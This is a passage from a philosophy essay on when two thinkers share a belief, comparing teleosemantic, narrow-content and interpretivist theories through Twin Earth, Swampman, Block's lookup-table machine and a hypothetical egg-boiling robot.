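A functionalist can accept all of this by extending the role into the world. The definition of believing that the kettle is boiling already did this by mentioning steam and a kettle. On this view, called "long-arm" functionalism, Oscar₁'s belief has a different role from Oscar₂'s because Oscar₁ sees, drinks and boils H2O. Twin Earth is a problem only for roles that include nothing outside the body. But once the role includes the liquid, functional-role semantics is a kind of externalism and, like other kinds,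 it must explain which relations to the liquid matter.

### Dogs, and horses in poor light

A causal theory, on which a state means "dog" because dogs cause it, has difficulty explaining error. Someone who sees a horse at dusk may take it for a dog, so horses in poor light can cause the state too. A causal theorist therefore has to explain why the state doesn't mean "dog or horse in poor light". That meaning would rule out error, just as the toy theory about red walls did. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *Teleological Functionalism* (1997), a doctoral dissertation, says that theories of this kind need a principled way to exclude the cases in which a state occurs in the wrong circumstances. Defining the right circumstances as those in which only dogs cause the state would be circular.

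Fodor's own solution was that the wrong causes depend on the right ones. Horses at dusk cause the state only because they look like dogs. If dogs didn't cause it, horses wouldn't either, but dogs would still cause it if horses didn't. The state means "dog" because this dependence runs only one way.

This is ingenious, and it doesn't matter whether the state is a firing pattern or a voltage. But one can ask why the dependence runs in that direction, and answering that the state means "dog" would assume what the theory was supposed to explain. Twin Earth adds a harder problem. If someone shipped XYZ to Earth, it would cause Oscar₁'s "water" thoughts because it looks and tastes exactly like H2O, and it isn't obvious why that link should depend on the link with H2O. The natural reply is that Oscar₁ grew up with H2O, but this appeals to his history.

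### What a state is for

Teleosemantics makes history central to content by starting from biological functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, its proponents usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. A heart that can't pump therefore still has the function of pumping. Likewise, if a state has the function of occurring when a dog is nearby but occurs when there is only a horse, it has malfunctioned, and its content is still "dog".

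In Millikan's version, what a representation means depends on how an organism uses it. A honeybee's dance sends other bees off in a certain direction, and this behaviour evolved because there was often nectar where they went. She holds that the dance represents nectar at that place because the bees' flight can do what it evolved to do only if nectar is there.

Fred Dretske gave learning a larger role. Suppose a state in an animal's brain tends to occur when water is near. If the animal is thirsty and gets a drink by approaching the water, learning can make that state cause the animal to approach, because of the state's connection with water. The state then has the function of indicating water. Dretske thought this also explained how content can affect behaviour. A nerve signal makes the animal move, but the connection with water explains why that signal came to produce that movement. Learning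 matters for the running example because humans did not evolve to believe that water boils at 100 °C.

A state's function may not determine a single content, even given its full history. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its ancestors' ponds were mostly flies, and flies were food. So the frog's visual state might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing, and natural selection would have favoured the same frogs in each case. Karl Bergman notes that this problem has produced much discussion but no consensus. He suggests accepting that some representations really are indeterminate, much as some words are vague, and argues that this indeterminacy needn't extend to beliefs.

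Shea (2018) developed a version for the states that cognitive scientists study, in which evolution is only one source of functions. Roughly, an outcome is one of a system's "task functions" if the system produces it robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and does so because of natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival, or a designer's intention. A state's content then comes from a relation to the world that explains how the system produces the outcome. If a robot reliably takes eggs out of the water at the right time in warm and cold kitchens, partly because one of its voltages rises and falls with the water's temperature, that voltage represents the temperature.

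### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson, better known for his theory of interpretation, imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing a physical duplicate of him. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to recognise them. Most people find it natural to say that he has beliefs. But he has no ancestors or designer and has learned nothing, so on a historical theory his states have no functions and no content. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Millikan, David Papineau, Dretske and Karen Neander among the theorists who face this objection. Davidson himself thought that the duplicate would have no thoughts and couldn't recognise friends it had never met, and he didn't intend the case as an objection.

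This result is much more extreme than Twin Earth's. Oscar₂ has beliefs about a different liquid, whereas Swampman supposedly has no beliefs at all. Someone can accept what Putnam says about Oscar₂ and still think Swampman would begin to have thoughts about water as soon as he came across some.

One reply is that intuitions about so strange a case don't matter much. Teleosemantics can be a claim about a scientific kind, and people's intuitions don't decide whether whales are fish. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* (2025) presents the theory this way and treats Swampman as an illustration rather than a counterexample. But the appeal to science may also count against teleosemantics. Cao points out that historical accounts of representation fit badly with practice in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers posit representations freely. A neuroscientist who examined Swampman's brain would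 find place cells working as they do in anyone else. Sebastián (2017), in *Functions and mental representation*, finds the main replies unsatisfactory and prefers a notion of function that doesn't depend on history.

Shea's account makes the result easier to accept. Swampman has no task functions when he steps out of the swamp. But once he starts learning from his mistakes, or staying alive by eating and drinking, some of the outcomes he produces acquire functions, and the states that help to produce them acquire content. He would lack content only briefly, and during that time he would have no record of success or failure for content to explain. I find this reply reasonable for the temperature of a robot's egg water or the activity of place cells, but less convincing for Swampman's apparent belief that water boils at 100 °C, which he could state in perfect English on his first morning.

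### What the twins have in common

Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ reach for a glass at the same moment and make the same inferences. A psychologist who gave them different beliefs would seem to be missing something, and many philosophers have concluded that the twins also share a *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside them. Philosophers call the kind of content that differs between them *broad*. Fodor's 1987 argument for narrow content is roughly this:

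1. Beliefs and desires cause behaviour by virtue of their content.
2. A thing's causal powers depend only on what it is like in itself, so duplicates have the same causal powers.
3. Duplicates can differ in broad content.
4. So beliefs must also have a narrow content, and that is the content that causes behaviour.

An analogy supports the second premise. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a weight that someone on Earth can't, but this doesn't make her stronger, because a fair comparison would put them both in the same place. Likewise, Oscar₂ would get H2O from the tap if he lived on Earth.

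Burge replied that scientists often classify things by what they do in their normal environment. A heart and an organ that pumps waste might be so alike that a surgeon could swap them, but a biologist would still classify them differently. Burge accepted that causes act locally but denied that this determines how to classify things. I think he is right that broad content can have a place in science. But we still need to explain what the twins have in common, and Fodor's argument isn't the only one for doing so.

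Kripke's example of Pierre gives another reason. Pierre grows up in France and believes what he hears about a pretty city called "Londres". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and decides that the city they call "London" is not pretty. He never realises that both names refer to the same city. In terms of broad content, he believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't, but he hasn't reasoned badly. Narrow content could separate the two beliefs, since he thinks of the city in two different ways.

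Philosophers have struggled to say what narrow content is. One candidate is the internal role in Block's two-factor theory. But a role by itself doesn't make a belief true or false, so Block left open whether the role is itself content or only helps to determine content. Fodor proposed that a narrow content is a mathematical function from contexts to broad contents. Take the belief that the twins express with "water is wet". On Earth, the function gives the content that H2O is wet, and on Twin Earth it gives the content that XYZ is wet. A narrow content of this kind also has no truth value without a context. Fodor later gave up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

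Two-dimensional theories are meant to recover the truth conditions. Suppose Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks "that beaker contains water". The rows of this table list three contexts he could be in, and the columns list what the beaker might contain.

| Oscar's context | XYZ | H2O | Sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up with XYZ, and the beaker holds XYZ | **true** | false | false |
| Grew up with H2O, and the beaker holds H2O | false | **true** | false |
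| Grew up with H2O, and the beaker holds acid | false | true | **false** |

Each row is a broad content. Oscar can't tell which row is his, because he doesn't know any chemistry. But the diagonal, in bold, shows for each context whether his thought is true if he is actually in that context. The thought is true when the beaker holds the same liquid that he grew up calling "water". The twins share this diagonal content, and it can be true or false.

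Chalmers has a related version that doesn't require the thinker's thought to exist in every situation considered. He asks which complete ways the world might turn out to be would make a thought true. If our lakes turn out to have always held XYZ, then water is XYZ and the lakes contain water. By contrast, given that the lakes actually hold H2O, they wouldn't have contained water if they had held XYZ. On Chalmers's view, a thought's narrow content is the set of possibilities that make it true when we suppose that they are actual. To describe those possibilities, he needs a vocabulary that excludes words like "water", for which someone could construct a Twin Earth case. Critics doubt that enough words would remain.

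Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argued in 2018 that no version of narrow content will be useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they allow that thoughts can be assigned narrow contents, but think that a useful assignment must get the truth values right. Suppose two duplicates in identical offices each think "I am in room 250", but one is in 250 and the other in 251. Their thoughts have the same narrow content and they live in the same world, but only one of them is right. To fix this, a theorist has to make the truth of a content relative to a thinker as well as a world, and other examples show that it must also be relative to a time. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that the list will grow until it includes things that have no place in a notion of content. Thinkers and times seem harmless, since everyone needs them to deal with "I" and "now", so the argument depends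 on the later additions.

A simpler reason why narrow content doesn't help much with shared thoughts is that it guarantees only that duplicates think alike, and hardly anyone has a duplicate. Oscar and a chemist both believe that water is wet. Their beliefs have the same broad content, but the narrow contents differ because the two think of water in such different ways. Narrow content is therefore better suited to predicting what one person will infer than to explaining how different people agree.

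Which content matters may depend on the purpose. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam said he would use the English word "water" to translate a Twin Earth remark about a glass of "water". Whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. He still thought a dictionary should give the two words different meanings.

### A robot in two kitchens

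Suppose the robot has spent a year boiling eggs in a kitchen on Earth. Externalists have no reason to care that it runs on voltages. Water has caused its "water" states, the robot learned the word from people who use it to refer to H2O, and it has learned to do things that succeed only when there is water in the pan. If it has beliefs at all, most externalists would agree that it shares the cook's belief that water boils at 100 °C at sea level. A second robot from the same production line, after a year on Twin Earth, would have a belief about XYZ, even if its circuits and program were still identical to the first robot's.

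It is harder to say what a robot believes if it has just left the factory with "water boils at 100 °C at sea level" already in its memory. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* distinguishes the claim that content depends partly on the environment from the further claim that nobody can have a concept like that of water without having interacted with water. If the further claim is true, the new robot has no beliefs about water yet. But on Shea's account, its designers' intentions can give its states functions before it has had any contact with water. Kripke's causal chain might also connect the robot to water through the engineers who loaded the sentence, although the robot would have to intend to use "water" as they do, and it may be too soon to credit it with intentions. A language model is in a similar position, since it has been trained on the word "water" but has never interacted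 with water.

Moving a robot raises a further difficulty. If the owner takes the experienced robot from Earth to Twin Earth, its first thoughts there are presumably still about H2O, so it is mistaken when it calls the liquid in the tap "water". Many externalists think its thoughts would come to be about XYZ after long enough there. This shift need not correspond to any change inside the robot, and none of these theories specifies when it would happen.

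## Interpretivism: sameness as what the best interpretation assigns

If a robot had spent a long time on Twin Earth and its owner wondered what it believed, she would probably watch what it did, ask it questions, consider where it had been, and look for the beliefs and aims that made the best sense of all this together. She probably wouldn't start with a theory of causes or functions. Interpretivists think the best interpretation of this kind determines what the robot believes, so there is no further fact about its beliefs that the interpretation could get wrong.

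### Understanding a stranger

Davidson set out the problem of radical interpretation in 1973, adapting Quine's story of a linguist who has to translate an unknown language. The interpreter can't ask the speaker what he believes, because she wouldn't understand the answer. According to Gross in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Davidson allowed the interpreter evidence about which sentences the speaker holds true, or would prefer to be true, and in what circumstances. An interpreter can often tell that a speaker accepts a sentence before she knows what it means.

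Davidson's example was Kurt, who holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. If Kurt and the people he talks to generally accept this sentence when and only when it is raining near them, the interpreter has reason to think it is true exactly when it is raining near the speaker. But Kurt might accept it because it means "it is snowing" and he has mistaken the rain for snow. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the difficulty as a circle. To find out what Kurt's sentence means, the interpreter needs to know what he believes, and to find out what he believes, she needs to know what his sentence means.

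Davidson's solution was to use the principle of charity to hold belief constant while working out meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the interpreter to find Kurt's beliefs largely consistent. Correspondence requires her to assume that he is mostly right about his surroundings, so that when it is plainly raining she takes him to believe that it is. Davidson thought that without charity she would have no reason to treat Kurt's noises as speech.

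The interpreter also has to cover the whole language with a finite set of rules, which state how the truth of each sentence depends on its parts. This makes the evidence about one word much stronger. If she takes "Wasser" to mean alcohol, she has to credit Kurt with believing that alcohol fills the lakes, puts out fires and boils at 100 °C. She could explain one of these beliefs as a mistake, but she would have to explain hundreds that way, so it is much more reasonable to conclude that "Wasser" means water.

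Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) turns to decision theory for a model of how to find several unknowns at once. A person's choices depend on how likely she thinks various outcomes are and on how much she wants them, and an observer sees only the choices. Frank Ramsey had shown in the 1920s how to separate the two. Suppose a cook prefers tea to coffee and doesn't care in itself how a certain coin lands. She is indifferent between getting tea on heads and coffee on tails, and getting coffee on heads and tea on tails. If *p* is her degree of belief in heads, and *t* and *c* are the values she places on tea and coffee, then:

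- *pt* + (1 − *p*)*c* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*t*
- so (2*p* − 1)(*t* − *c*) = 0

She doesn't value tea and coffee equally, so *p* must be ½. The observer has found a degree of belief without asking about it, and can now use the coin to measure desires. If the cook is indifferent between a glass of water and the coin-toss for tea or coffee, she values water halfway between tea and coffee. Once the observer knows how much she values other drinks, those values can be used to measure her other beliefs.

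But Ramsey's method requires the observer to describe the gambles to the cook, so the two must already understand each other. Davidson wanted to start instead with a speaker's preferences among sentences that the interpreter doesn't yet understand, and to work out belief, desire and meaning together.

### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, posed the problem differently. He asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. These facts include Karl's history, his inner workings, and what would happen to him in other circumstances. Lewis imagined a "mighty knower" who has all of them, but only to dramatise the question. He wasn't asking how anybody could work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings in practice.

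Lewis proposed six constraints, which he took to be part of everyone's common-sense understanding of people.

| Principle | What a correct interpretation of Karl should do |
|---|---|
| Charity | Give him the beliefs and desires that he ought to have |
| Rationalization | Give him beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for his behaviour |
| Truthfulness | Give his sentences meanings on which he tries to say what is true and expects the same of others |
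| Generativity | Assign those meanings by a finite and fairly simple set of rules |
| Manifestation | Make what he is disposed to say a good guide to what he believes |
| Triangle | Give him the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Suppose Karl lowers an egg into a steaming pan. He might believe that the water is hot and want a cooked egg, or believe that the water is cold and want to rinse the egg. Either combination would give him a good reason to lower the egg, so an interpreter can't choose between them by rationalization alone. Charity supports the first, because Karl can see the steam and has burned himself on pans before. But an interpreter couldn't tell from charity alone that he wants an egg now rather than later. The interpreter has to use both constraints together, and the resulting interpretation has to fit the rest of Karl's life as well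 as this one action.

Under Lewis's principle of charity, some single way of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs when applied to our evidence, and roughly to Karl's when applied to his. Similarly, a shared set of basic values should lead to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's given his. The match is only rough because upbringing can also affect how people reason and what they value; Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example. This is better than a crude principle that would make Karl agree with us as far as possible, which Lewis thought was unfair to people whose experience has misled them. If Karl grew up high in the mountains, where water boils at 90 °C, and never heard about air pressure, he ought to believe that it boils at 90 °C everywhere.

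We are still the ones who judge what Karl ought to believe. Lewis imagines someone objecting that this is only our opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is fair as advice to an interpreter, but less satisfying as an account of what makes Karl's beliefs what they are, since people with worse judgment than ours could give the same reply and reach a different result.

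Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, using everything Karl does and treating his speech as just more behaviour, and then to work out what his sentences mean. Lewis thought Davidson relied too heavily on language and too little on the rest of what people do. The difference matters for a robot that boils eggs but can't talk. According to *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, only speakers have beliefs on Davidson's view, whereas Lewis's version of the problem extends to creatures without a language.

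In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) decided that he should have asked about Karl's kind as well as about Karl. He compared people to a mass-produced calculator, in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In one defective calculator, this state no longer has its usual effects. If we had only that calculator, we would have no reason to interpret the state as storing the number, but the state does store it because the calculator is of this model. Likewise, Karl believes something if the best scheme for interpreting his kind assigns him that belief, even if the scheme fits his own odd behaviour badly. This means that what Karl believes depends partly on other people. Lewis accepted this as a compromise, because he wanted to allow for exceptional cases without giving up the idea that beliefs are states inside the believer.

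Robert Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) develops Lewis's approach in three layers. The lowest consists of perceptions and intentions, which get their contents from their biological functions, much as in teleosemantics. Beliefs and desires form the next layer, and their correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent's actions most reasonable given what she has perceived. Words form the top layer and get their meanings from conventions that connect them with thoughts.

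Starting from perception and intention gives the interpreter much more evidence than bodily movements would. It also makes the theory partly externalist from the beginning. If the functions in the lowest layer depend on history, Williams needs an account of Swampman. Williams also thinks charity should favour more than consistency and the efficient pursuit of one's aims. An interpreter could interpret almost anybody as consistent and efficient by pairing absurd beliefs with absurd desires. To exclude these interpretations, charity has to favour beliefs that the evidence supports and aims that are worth having.

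### Predicting from belief

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) starts with prediction instead of translation. Someone can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physical stance, by applying the laws of physics to its parts, or from the design stance, by assuming that it will do what it was built to do. For a person or a chess computer, it is usually more practical to adopt the *intentional stance*, which treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. By and large, it ought to believe the truths that matter to its interests and have come within its experience. An interpreter can also attribute false beliefs, but has to explain how they arose, usually by citing many true ones. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a barstool is right about the stool and about being in a bar.

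Dennett imagines that Mrs Gardner's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. An ordinary person who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. This would look like magic to a Martian who knew all of physics but had never thought of people as having beliefs, because the Martian could make the same prediction only by calculating the path of every relevant particle, including those in all the cars the husband avoids on the way.

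The Martian would also miss a regularity in the world. A stockbroker can order 500 shares by making any of indefinitely many different finger movements and sounds, and the effect on the market will be much the same. Someone could predict the exact movements without noticing this. For Dennett, a system has a belief if the most predictive interpretation of it from the intentional stance includes that belief. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but their choice doesn't affect whether it works.

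Dennett's standard could easily count too many things as believers. A lectern stays exactly where it would stay if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because this interpretation yields no predictions that we couldn't already make. He does grant a simple thermostat something like a belief that the room is too cold, but there isn't much reason to say that this state is about temperature, because the same mechanism with different attachments could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

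Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat eyes that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, fewer alternative interpretations fit, until it is practically impossible to find another setting in which the device would work. By then its states are about heat and about this room. Dennett thinks real belief does not suddenly begin at any point in this process. He also grants that the interpretation is incomplete without facts about where the system actually is. For example, someone's belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in her own cellar, not its twin on Twin Earth.

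### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a test from information theory to argue that beliefs, on this view, are more than a convenient way of talking. A message describing a picture made of 900 black or white dots can always list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars, a much shorter message will do, such as "ten rows, each with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on". If a few dots are out of place, the message can list them as exceptions and still be shorter than the full list, but with too many exceptions it saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

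His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. If exactly two of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next step. If exactly three are on, it will be on, and otherwise it will be off. These rules are the grid's complete physics, yet some groups of cells travel across it, destroy other groups or repair themselves. Mathematicians have shown that one could build a general-purpose computer from such groups. By one estimate, a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells.

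Such a computer could run a chess program. An observer could predict its future by applying the rules to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that the cells were playing chess could usually predict it by working out White's best move. This shortcut takes far less computation but is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may damage the machine. It would also work for the same program on a laptop, and for a human player with a similar grasp of the game. The cells, the laptop and the person could all be trying to save a queen, although the only pattern they share is the one visible from the intentional stance.

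Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which no one expects to find by cutting an object open. Fodor, however, thought the intentional stance works because the brain contains sentences in an inner language, one for each belief. Dennett agreed that something like this might be true, but regarded it as a separate hypothesis about the brain. The pattern in people's behaviour would be real even if several different mechanisms produced it. So two systems could both have the belief about boiling water even if one stored the fact in a single place and the other spread it through its whole network.

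Compression supports Dennett's claim that there is something objective to interpret, but the test for a real pattern doesn't distinguish beliefs from other patterns. The orbit of a planet and the stripes of a zebra also allow shorter descriptions. In Dennett's view, a pattern is one of belief because the things that the interpreter attributes are rationally connected.

### When two thinkers share a content, and who decides

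According to interpretivism, two states have the same content if and only if the correct interpretations of their owners assign them the same content. Interpretivists like Dennett don't require a separate inner state for each belief, so for them it is better to compare whole systems. The cook and the robot share a belief if the correct interpretation of each includes that belief.

The criterion doesn't determine what interpretivists should say about Twin Earth. Davidson's interpreter has to consider what in Oscar₁'s surroundings makes him hold his sentences true, so the two Oscars get different beliefs. Lewis wanted his interpretation to specify narrow beliefs. He said Pierre's beliefs would have been the same if the pretty city called "Londres" had been Bristol. On this approach, the two Oscars share their beliefs. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker calls Lewis's approach the most explicit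 and well-developed internalist strategy he knows of.

The name "interpretivism" covers three views. On one of them, people have beliefs because somebody interprets them as having beliefs. Critics often take this to be what interpretivism means, but hardly any leading interpretivists hold it. The three views differ on what a castaway would believe if nobody was ever going to interpret her.

If content is relative to an actual interpreter, she believes nothing, at least until somebody finds her. Richard Rorty's view, as Dennett describes it, comes closest to this. It holds that the pattern of someone's beliefs is only in the eyes of the beholders. Readers have often attributed the view to Dennett, and he admits that his earlier work invited this reading. But he thought it would be intolerable for one creature to be a believer from one observer's point of view and not from a cleverer observer's.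 Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, reports that people have also complained that Davidson makes thought relative to an interpreter.

This view is a bad basis for an account of shared content, because the cook and the robot could share a belief relative to one observer but not another. It also gives interpreters' own limitations too much influence. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* gives the example of creatures that are very like us but see ultraviolet light, as bees do. Our inability to see ultraviolet colours would be no reason to deny that these creatures have beliefs about them. A correct interpretation of a lion also has to respect the lion's concerns, even if they are very different from ours.

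Davidson himself held that an ideal, fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes. So the castaway can have beliefs, since such an interpreter could work them out if one were there. On Kathrin Glüer's reading of Davidson, which *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* discusses, the evidence must also be of a sort that ordinary people can get. Speakers communicate meanings to each other, so the basis of meaning can't be hidden from them.

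For Lewis and Williams, the castaway's beliefs are the ones assigned by the theory that best satisfies the constraints, even if nobody holds that theory or could work it out. Dennett's definition in terms of the most predictive interpretation is similar, but he gives observers a small role. He thinks two patterns may fit someone equally well, in which case the choice between them is up to the observer.

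An interpreter who knew everything and never made a mistake would presumably choose the best theory, so mentioning her usually makes no difference, but it does if her evidence is limited. Lewis's physical facts include all the wiring in Karl's head, whereas ordinary people know little about each other's wiring. Two systems that behave alike but work very differently inside may therefore have the same beliefs by Davidson's standard and different ones by Lewis's.

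### Different programs, one belief

Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988) brings interpretation into the argument about functional roles. His machine tables had already allowed creatures made of different materials to share a mental state. He now argued that creatures with different programs could share a belief too. Applied to the running example, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who believe that water boils at 100 °C at sea level differ in what else they believe, in how they weigh evidence, and in what they would infer from it.
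2. Other possible creatures could hold the belief and reason in ways that differ from ours even more.
3. So there is no single computational state that everyone who holds the belief is in.
4. A functionalist could put all the different computational states into one class, but would need a rule that determined which states belonged to it.
5. In practice, we decide that a state belongs by judging that it is reasonable to interpret its owner as having the belief. This judgment can draw on anything we know about the world and about what is reasonable, and there is no prospect of replacing it with a computational rule.

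The early steps of Putnam's argument are convincing. A pupil who learned the boiling point from a rhyme and an engineer who derives it from a table of vapour pressures are unlikely to run the same program, yet they clearly agree about it. The last step is less secure. We may judge sameness of belief by interpretation, but doctors once judged by symptoms whether two patients had the same disease, and the symptoms weren't what made it the same disease. The argument leads to interpretivism only if we add that there is nothing further for our interpretations to be right or wrong about. Putnam himself was mainly arguing that belief doesn't reduce to computation.

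Functionalists can also say that they never needed to require the same program. A role described in common-sense terms, such as "usually leads someone who wants a boiled egg to wait for the bubbles", leaves both the program and the material open. Lewis's six principles can be read as describing such a role. He thought that they implicitly define belief, desire and meaning, much as his tea-making kind of definition does, so he was both a functionalist and an interpretivist. Davidson wasn't a functionalist, because he thought that the standards of rationality have no counterpart in physical theory.

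Interpretivism also explains why thoughts are multiply realizable. The constraints on a correct interpretation concern what a system has been exposed to, what it does, and how well its beliefs and desires fit together. They don't depend on whether the system is made of nerve cells or silicon. If a person satisfies them under an interpretation that includes the belief about boiling water, a system made of something else can too, provided its circumstances and behaviour are relevantly similar. Dennett compares this to spark plugs. Plugs of many different designs will fit the socket and run the engine, and someone who doesn't know this hasn't understood how the engine works.

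This shows only that one belief could have different realizers. Engineers and biologists would have to find out how many there actually are, and interpretivism doesn't guarantee that a robot of any particular design will produce the behaviour needed to share our beliefs. But an interpretivist who keeps the criterion must accept multiple realizability, unless she thinks that only nerve cells could ever produce the right behaviour. Accepting multiple realizability doesn't commit anyone to interpretivism. Fodor accepted it but thought that belief required sentences in an inner language. When a functionalist and an interpretivist agree that the cook and the robot share a belief despite their different materials, their only remaining disagreement is about what sharing it consists in.

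### A machine with every answer written down

In 1981 Block described a machine that seems to show that good behaviour isn't enough for thought. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour, choosing the machine's lines by imagining what some particular person would say. There are finitely many, because people can type only so much in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. Each time the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would converse as well as a person and could tell the judge at what temperature water boils. Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

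Block used the example against the idea that intelligence is just a capacity to converse sensibly, but it also threatens Dennett's account of belief. The judge can predict the machine much better by treating it as a rational agent than by guessing at random.

Dennett's discussion of complexity in *True Believers* suggests a reply, although it doesn't mention Block's machine. Small increases in what a system can do tend to require enormous increases in its internal complexity, unless it has some economical way of generating its behaviour. If a judge could choose among only a thousand sensible remarks at each of thirty turns, a table would have to cover 1000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sequences of remarks. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So anything we actually meet that can be interpreted this richly must have something much more economical than a table inside it.

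This is a good reason to trust the intentional stance in practice, but it doesn't show that the machine, if it could exist, would lack beliefs. Dennett's definition seems to imply that it would have them. Block anticipated the point about size and replied that what intelligence is shouldn't depend on the limits of our universe. A defender of Dennett can accept that the machine would have beliefs and say we are reluctant to agree because we imagine a short list on a few sheets of paper, but this commits interpretivism to a rather unattractive conclusion.

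Lewis has a better reply, because his physical facts include what goes on inside the machine. A belief that water boils at 100 °C should persist for a while, combine with different desires, and explain many different answers. But in the table, the answer about the boiling point on the third turn and the advice about eggs on the twelfth come from separate entries, and a programmer could change one without affecting the other. Lewis's best scheme assigns beliefs based on a system's physical states and their causal roles, and none of the table's states has the right role.

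The reply also raises a problem, because once inner organisation counts, we have to decide how much of it a believer needs. This was the main difficulty for functional-role semantics. Lewis would at least have to require that the answers we explain by a single belief have a common cause. This is much weaker than requiring believers to run the same program, and Putnam's pupil and engineer could both meet it.

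Peacocke added a complication in 1983 by imagining a body that looks human but is linked by radio to a computer on Mars. The computer has a vast but finite list specifying what a typical human would do given any past history and present stimulation, and it makes the body do that. Anyone who met the body would take it for a person and could interpret its behaviour as successfully as a person's, but Peacocke thought it had no beliefs.

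This verdict could be due to the computer working from a list or to the controls being on another planet. Working from a list makes the computer a version of Block's machine, and the same replies apply. Distance by itself doesn't seem to matter, since a kitchen robot could do all its computing in the building next door and still be a single system. If the controller on Mars were a human who saw through the body's eyes and moved its limbs, we would say the beliefs behind the body's actions were hers.

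The criterion for shared content compares the correct interpretations of two states' owners, and so takes for granted who those owners are. The remote-control case shows that an interpreter who looks only at a body may have the wrong owner. An account that relied only on observed behaviour would credit the body with beliefs that belong to somebody on Mars. Lewis can avoid this by considering where the causes of the behaviour are.

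### Who interprets the interpreter?

Suppose the cook believes something only because an interpreter attributes the belief to her. To attribute a belief, the interpreter must have thoughts about the cook. Those thoughts need a second interpreter, whose thoughts need a third, and so on without end. The cook and the first interpreter could stop the regress by interpreting each other, but then each would have thoughts only because the other already did. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* quotes Williams's complaint that an account of this sort would generate "a morass of circularities".

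The objection defeats any view on which content depends on an actual interpreter. It doesn't affect Lewis, because the mighty knower isn't part of his theory. Given the physical facts about Karl, one interpretation satisfies the constraints better than the others, and it would do so even if Karl were alone in the universe. Davidson needs only a possible interpreter. He describes her as already having thoughts and a language, but this is circular only if he is trying to explain thought in terms that don't presuppose it. He was trying to show how belief, desire and meaning depend on each other, and he didn't think anyone could reduce them to something else.

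Dennett is harder to classify, because he identifies the relevant patterns as those that interpreters can discern from the intentional stance. Tadeusz Zawidzki defends him by pointing out that the stance also applies to whoever adopts it. An interpreter's own behaviour has a pattern of the same kind, which another interpreter could discern but which exists whether or not anyone discerns it. There is no regress of facts, because each stage involves only behaviour and dispositions to behave.

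This seems right, but the explanation may still be partly circular. Dennett has to appeal to what an agent ought to believe to say which patterns are patterns of belief, and Lewis's principle of charity does the same. A purely physical explanation of thought would still need a physical account of what makes one belief more reasonable than another. Lewis hoped that such an account was possible if the language of physics was taken broadly enough. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* concludes that it isn't, and that an interpreter has to use notions such as truth that don't appear in physics. The paper nevertheless allows that the physical facts may determine all the facts about belief. In that case, no physical duplicate of the cook, in a duplicate of her world, could disagree with her about when water boils.

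## Whether minds with different beliefs can share a concept

A physical duplicate of the cook would agree with her about everything. Ordinary people who agree that water boils at 100 °C disagree about a great many other things, and this causes trouble for functional-role semantics. The trouble comes from an argument like this:

1. The content of a thought depends on the inferences that connect it with the thinker's other thoughts.
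2. There is no principled way to pick out some of these inferences as the ones that matter.
3. So they all matter.
4. No two people make all the same inferences.
5. So no two people have thoughts with the same content.

If this is right, people don't share concepts either. A concept is a component that can recur in different thoughts. For example, the thoughts that water boils and that lakes contain water both include the concept of water.

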